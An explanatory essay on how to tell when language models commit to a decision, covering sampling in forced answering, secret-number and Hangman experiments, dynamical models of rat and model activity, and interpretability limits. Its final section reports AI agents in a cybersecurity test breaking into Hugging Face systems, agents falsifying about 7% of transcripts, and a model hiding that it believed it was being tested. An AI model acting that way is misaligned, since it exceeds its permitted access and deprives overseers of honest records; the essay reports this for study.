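Later evidence can cancel random noise in an accumulator's running total, but a randomly sampled token stays in the text, and the model treats it as part of the record. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sampled one of ten options and then placed that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases. If the option had a probability of 12% beforehand, a single random pick would raise it to about 99% without any new evidence, which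 would look like a sudden decision on a graph.

Sampling can also produce an answer to which the model assigns a lower probability. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how often events occurred. The sampling settings usually ruled out the false answer. Where they did not, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these were sampled even though the true answer was more probable. Researchers who use forced answering should therefore record the probabilities of the answers instead of relying on one sampled reply.

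### The cost of waiting

An observer who lost nothing by waiting could collect evidence forever. Where the bound should be depends on how much the observer loses by waiting. Training penalizes delay for some agents, by discounting future rewards in the dot task and by penalizing each move in Sokoban.

Whether a reasoning model has an incentive to stop reasoning depends on what its developers reward. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses c points for each token. Writing n more tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than c × n. With c = 0.0001, another 500 tokens would have to add more than 5 percentage points. This training rewards stopping when further reasoning would help little, which could produce something like a decision bound.

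If c is 0, extra tokens don't reduce the reward until the model reaches its length limit, so it has no incentive to stop once it is confident. The limit acts only as a deadline. The length of the reasoning may then reflect patterns learned in training more than a balance between speed and accuracy. Researchers who want to treat reasoning length as a response time need to know whether the developers used a reward that penalizes extra tokens.

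### A choice that was never made

Trying to find when an agent committed to a decision assumes that it made one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a case where it may not have. A person hosting a game of 20 questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a language model may answer the questions without having picked one. When the player gives up and asks for the object, the model generates one that fits its previous answers, and it might name a different one if asked again from the same point.

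Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how such answers change during a game. They told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbers, and a second model tried to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the first model, only in the copy, which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, even at temperature 0. For most models, the answer changed at least once in every game. The researchers interpreted this as drift in the model's internal belief about its number.

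Shkolnikov argues that these models may have had no choice that could drift. A language model's weights are fixed, so its internal activity depends only on the text so far. Suppose that two runs contain the same instruction to choose a number secretly and the same reply, "DONE". Every unit then has the same activity in both runs, so no probe could tell them apart at that point. If the model later says "3" in one run and "7" in the other, the difference must have arisen after "DONE". Two people who both say "done", by contrast, may already have different numbers in mind.

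Later answers can change even without sampling, because each question adds text to the model's input. Shkolnikov's options were 80, 70, 66, 21, 51, 98, 41, 34, 84 and 47. Suppose the model would output 21 if asked at the start. The experimenter then adds a question about whether the number is above 50, with the scripted reply "yes". Only six options still fit, and they exclude 21. The model now has to give a different number, which looks like a change of mind even though it had never chosen 21.

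In the experiment, Shkolnikov scripted the whole conversation and asked for the choice at up to six points. When the model was only told to choose, its answers were spread across the ten options and changed between points, much as Luo, Xu and colleagues had found. In another condition, the prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift between points fell to essentially zero. In a separate test that asked for the number itself, both models gave the established choice in all 160 cases.

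The second condition was easy because the model only had to read the choice back from the text, but it does show that the models could keep a secret choice once they had one. The argument from identical texts is stronger, but it excludes only a choice that differs between runs. A model could still choose the same option every time it received the same prompt. The wide spread of answers makes that unlikely here, but it would be harder to rule out in a model that strongly favoured one option.

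In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning to prove a limit on agents whose only memory is the public conversation. If a Hangman game has reached "_ A _ E", the secret word could be "game" or "cake", and a guess of M requires a different reply for each. The agent has the same text in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities to its possible replies and can't be reliably right in both. The proof has the same gap as Shkolnikov's argument, because an agent that always chose "game" after the same opening could play consistently.

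After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues asked each model to reveal its word. In separate copies of the game, they asked whether the secret was that word or one of four others that also fitted. Four models succeeded, confirming the revealed word and no other, in just 2% to 12% of games. Standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. When the researchers kept it, the success rate rose to between 82% and 98%. A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well for three of the four.

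A model can therefore make a lasting secret choice if it has somewhere to store that choice, but storage alone may not be enough. When Qwen3 32B played a patient with a secret illness, it was consistent in only 16% of games, even when all its reasoning was kept.

### Input-driven and self-driven activity

In rats, clicks drive neural activity early in a decision, and the brain's own dynamics take over later. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint, looks for a similar distinction in language models. It describes activity x at each step as

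x(t + 1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t) + noise

Here u is the outside input, B describes its effect, and A describes how the existing activity carries forward. The preprint measures how much of the variation in the next state the input predicts by itself, and how much more can be predicted by adding the current state. If the input's share is larger, the preprint labels the system input-driven.

In the rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, the input's share was 0.10 and the current state added 0.73. In five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the input's share was 0.48 to 0.56 and the current state added 0.26 to 0.33. The rat cortex therefore looked driven mainly by its own current state, while the models looked driven more by their input.

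Whether a system is labeled input-driven or self-driven depends on how the analyst describes its input. The main analysis used two numbers per step for the rats' input and eight for the models'. When the models' input was also reduced to two numbers, the input's share in two of the models fell from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, and both changed from input-driven to self-driven. The rats remained self-driven with eight numbers, so the difference was still there when both inputs used eight. But eight numbers derived from the value and timing of a reward carry different information from eight that describe a word, and the rats and models were doing different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about how either system makes decisions.

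The preprint also tests for a change at commitment, using the recordings from the rats that judged clicks. The dominant eigenvalue of A, which is the factor by which the slowest-fading disturbance shrinks at each 25-millisecond step, rose from about 0.90 before commitment to 0.93 afterwards. The time for a disturbance to halve would therefore increase from about 165 to 240 milliseconds, although the method is more reliable for the direction of the change than for these exact values. The language models showed no significant rise as they generated text, but the test was too noisy to detect or exclude one as small as the rats'.

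The most informative experiment used small networks that learned to judge simulated clicks. Eighteen recurrent networks and eighteen non-recurrent ones, including transformers, reached nearly the same accuracy, but the eigenvalue rose more at commitment in the recurrent group. With a delay after the clicks, each of the three recurrent designs showed a larger typical change than any of the three non-recurrent designs. Without the delay, the designs overlapped. Networks can therefore make similarly accurate decisions while differing in a signal that marks commitment in rats, so a transformer that lacks this signal may still have committed to a decision.

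### What artificial agents make possible

Artificial agents allow experiments that would be impossible in an animal. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) notes that language models offer more limited behavioural evidence but much greater internal access. Even Bondy and colleagues' recordings covered only a small fraction of a rat's brain, whereas a researcher with a network's weights can record every unit. These recordings can reveal information missing from the model's output. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in strategic games, beliefs about hidden information were more accurate when decoded from models' internal activity than when stated in their output.

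Researchers can also replay an agent's run exactly. Kiani and colleagues had to compare different trials to estimate what a monkey would have chosen earlier. Shkolnikov could save a model's state and restore it for each question, so no question affected the answer to another.

Researchers can also check a probe by restarting the model many times from the same token, a method Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used to forecast a model's answer. If 60 of 100 restarts end in A and 40 in B, the model had not committed at that token, even if the probe strongly favoured A. If all 100 end in A, new evidence may still change the choice, which researchers can test by adding such evidence to further copies.

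Interventions are also easier to repeat in a network than in a brain, because a researcher can edit one unit, run the network, undo the edit and try another, as many times as computing resources allow. Replay is harder when an agent acts in the outside world, because researchers can't rewind a live website or another person along with the model. They need a simulated environment or a complete recording of the outside world's responses to the agent.

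### Limits on use with deployed models

Most of these experiments require the model's weights, which companies often keep private for their strongest models. Even investigators working with the developer may lack access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's report that its investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators had to rely largely on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

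An outside user who can't see or restart a model's hidden reasoning can't apply forced answering to it. Written reasoning may also become less informative if models do more of the work without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes reading internal activity more important.

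The test tasks are also much simpler than the work of deployed agents. Most have a short list of possible answers, which researchers can use to train a probe. A software agent may make hundreds of linked decisions, with no such list for any of them. Henry also cites *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought.

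Tools that translate internal activity into text could remove the need for a list of answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training one language model to describe a snapshot of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly require the descriptions to be true. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

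If an activation-to-text tool described a model as having chosen an option, researchers would still need to check that the description predicted the model's action and that contrary evidence no longer changed that action. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on these tools, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
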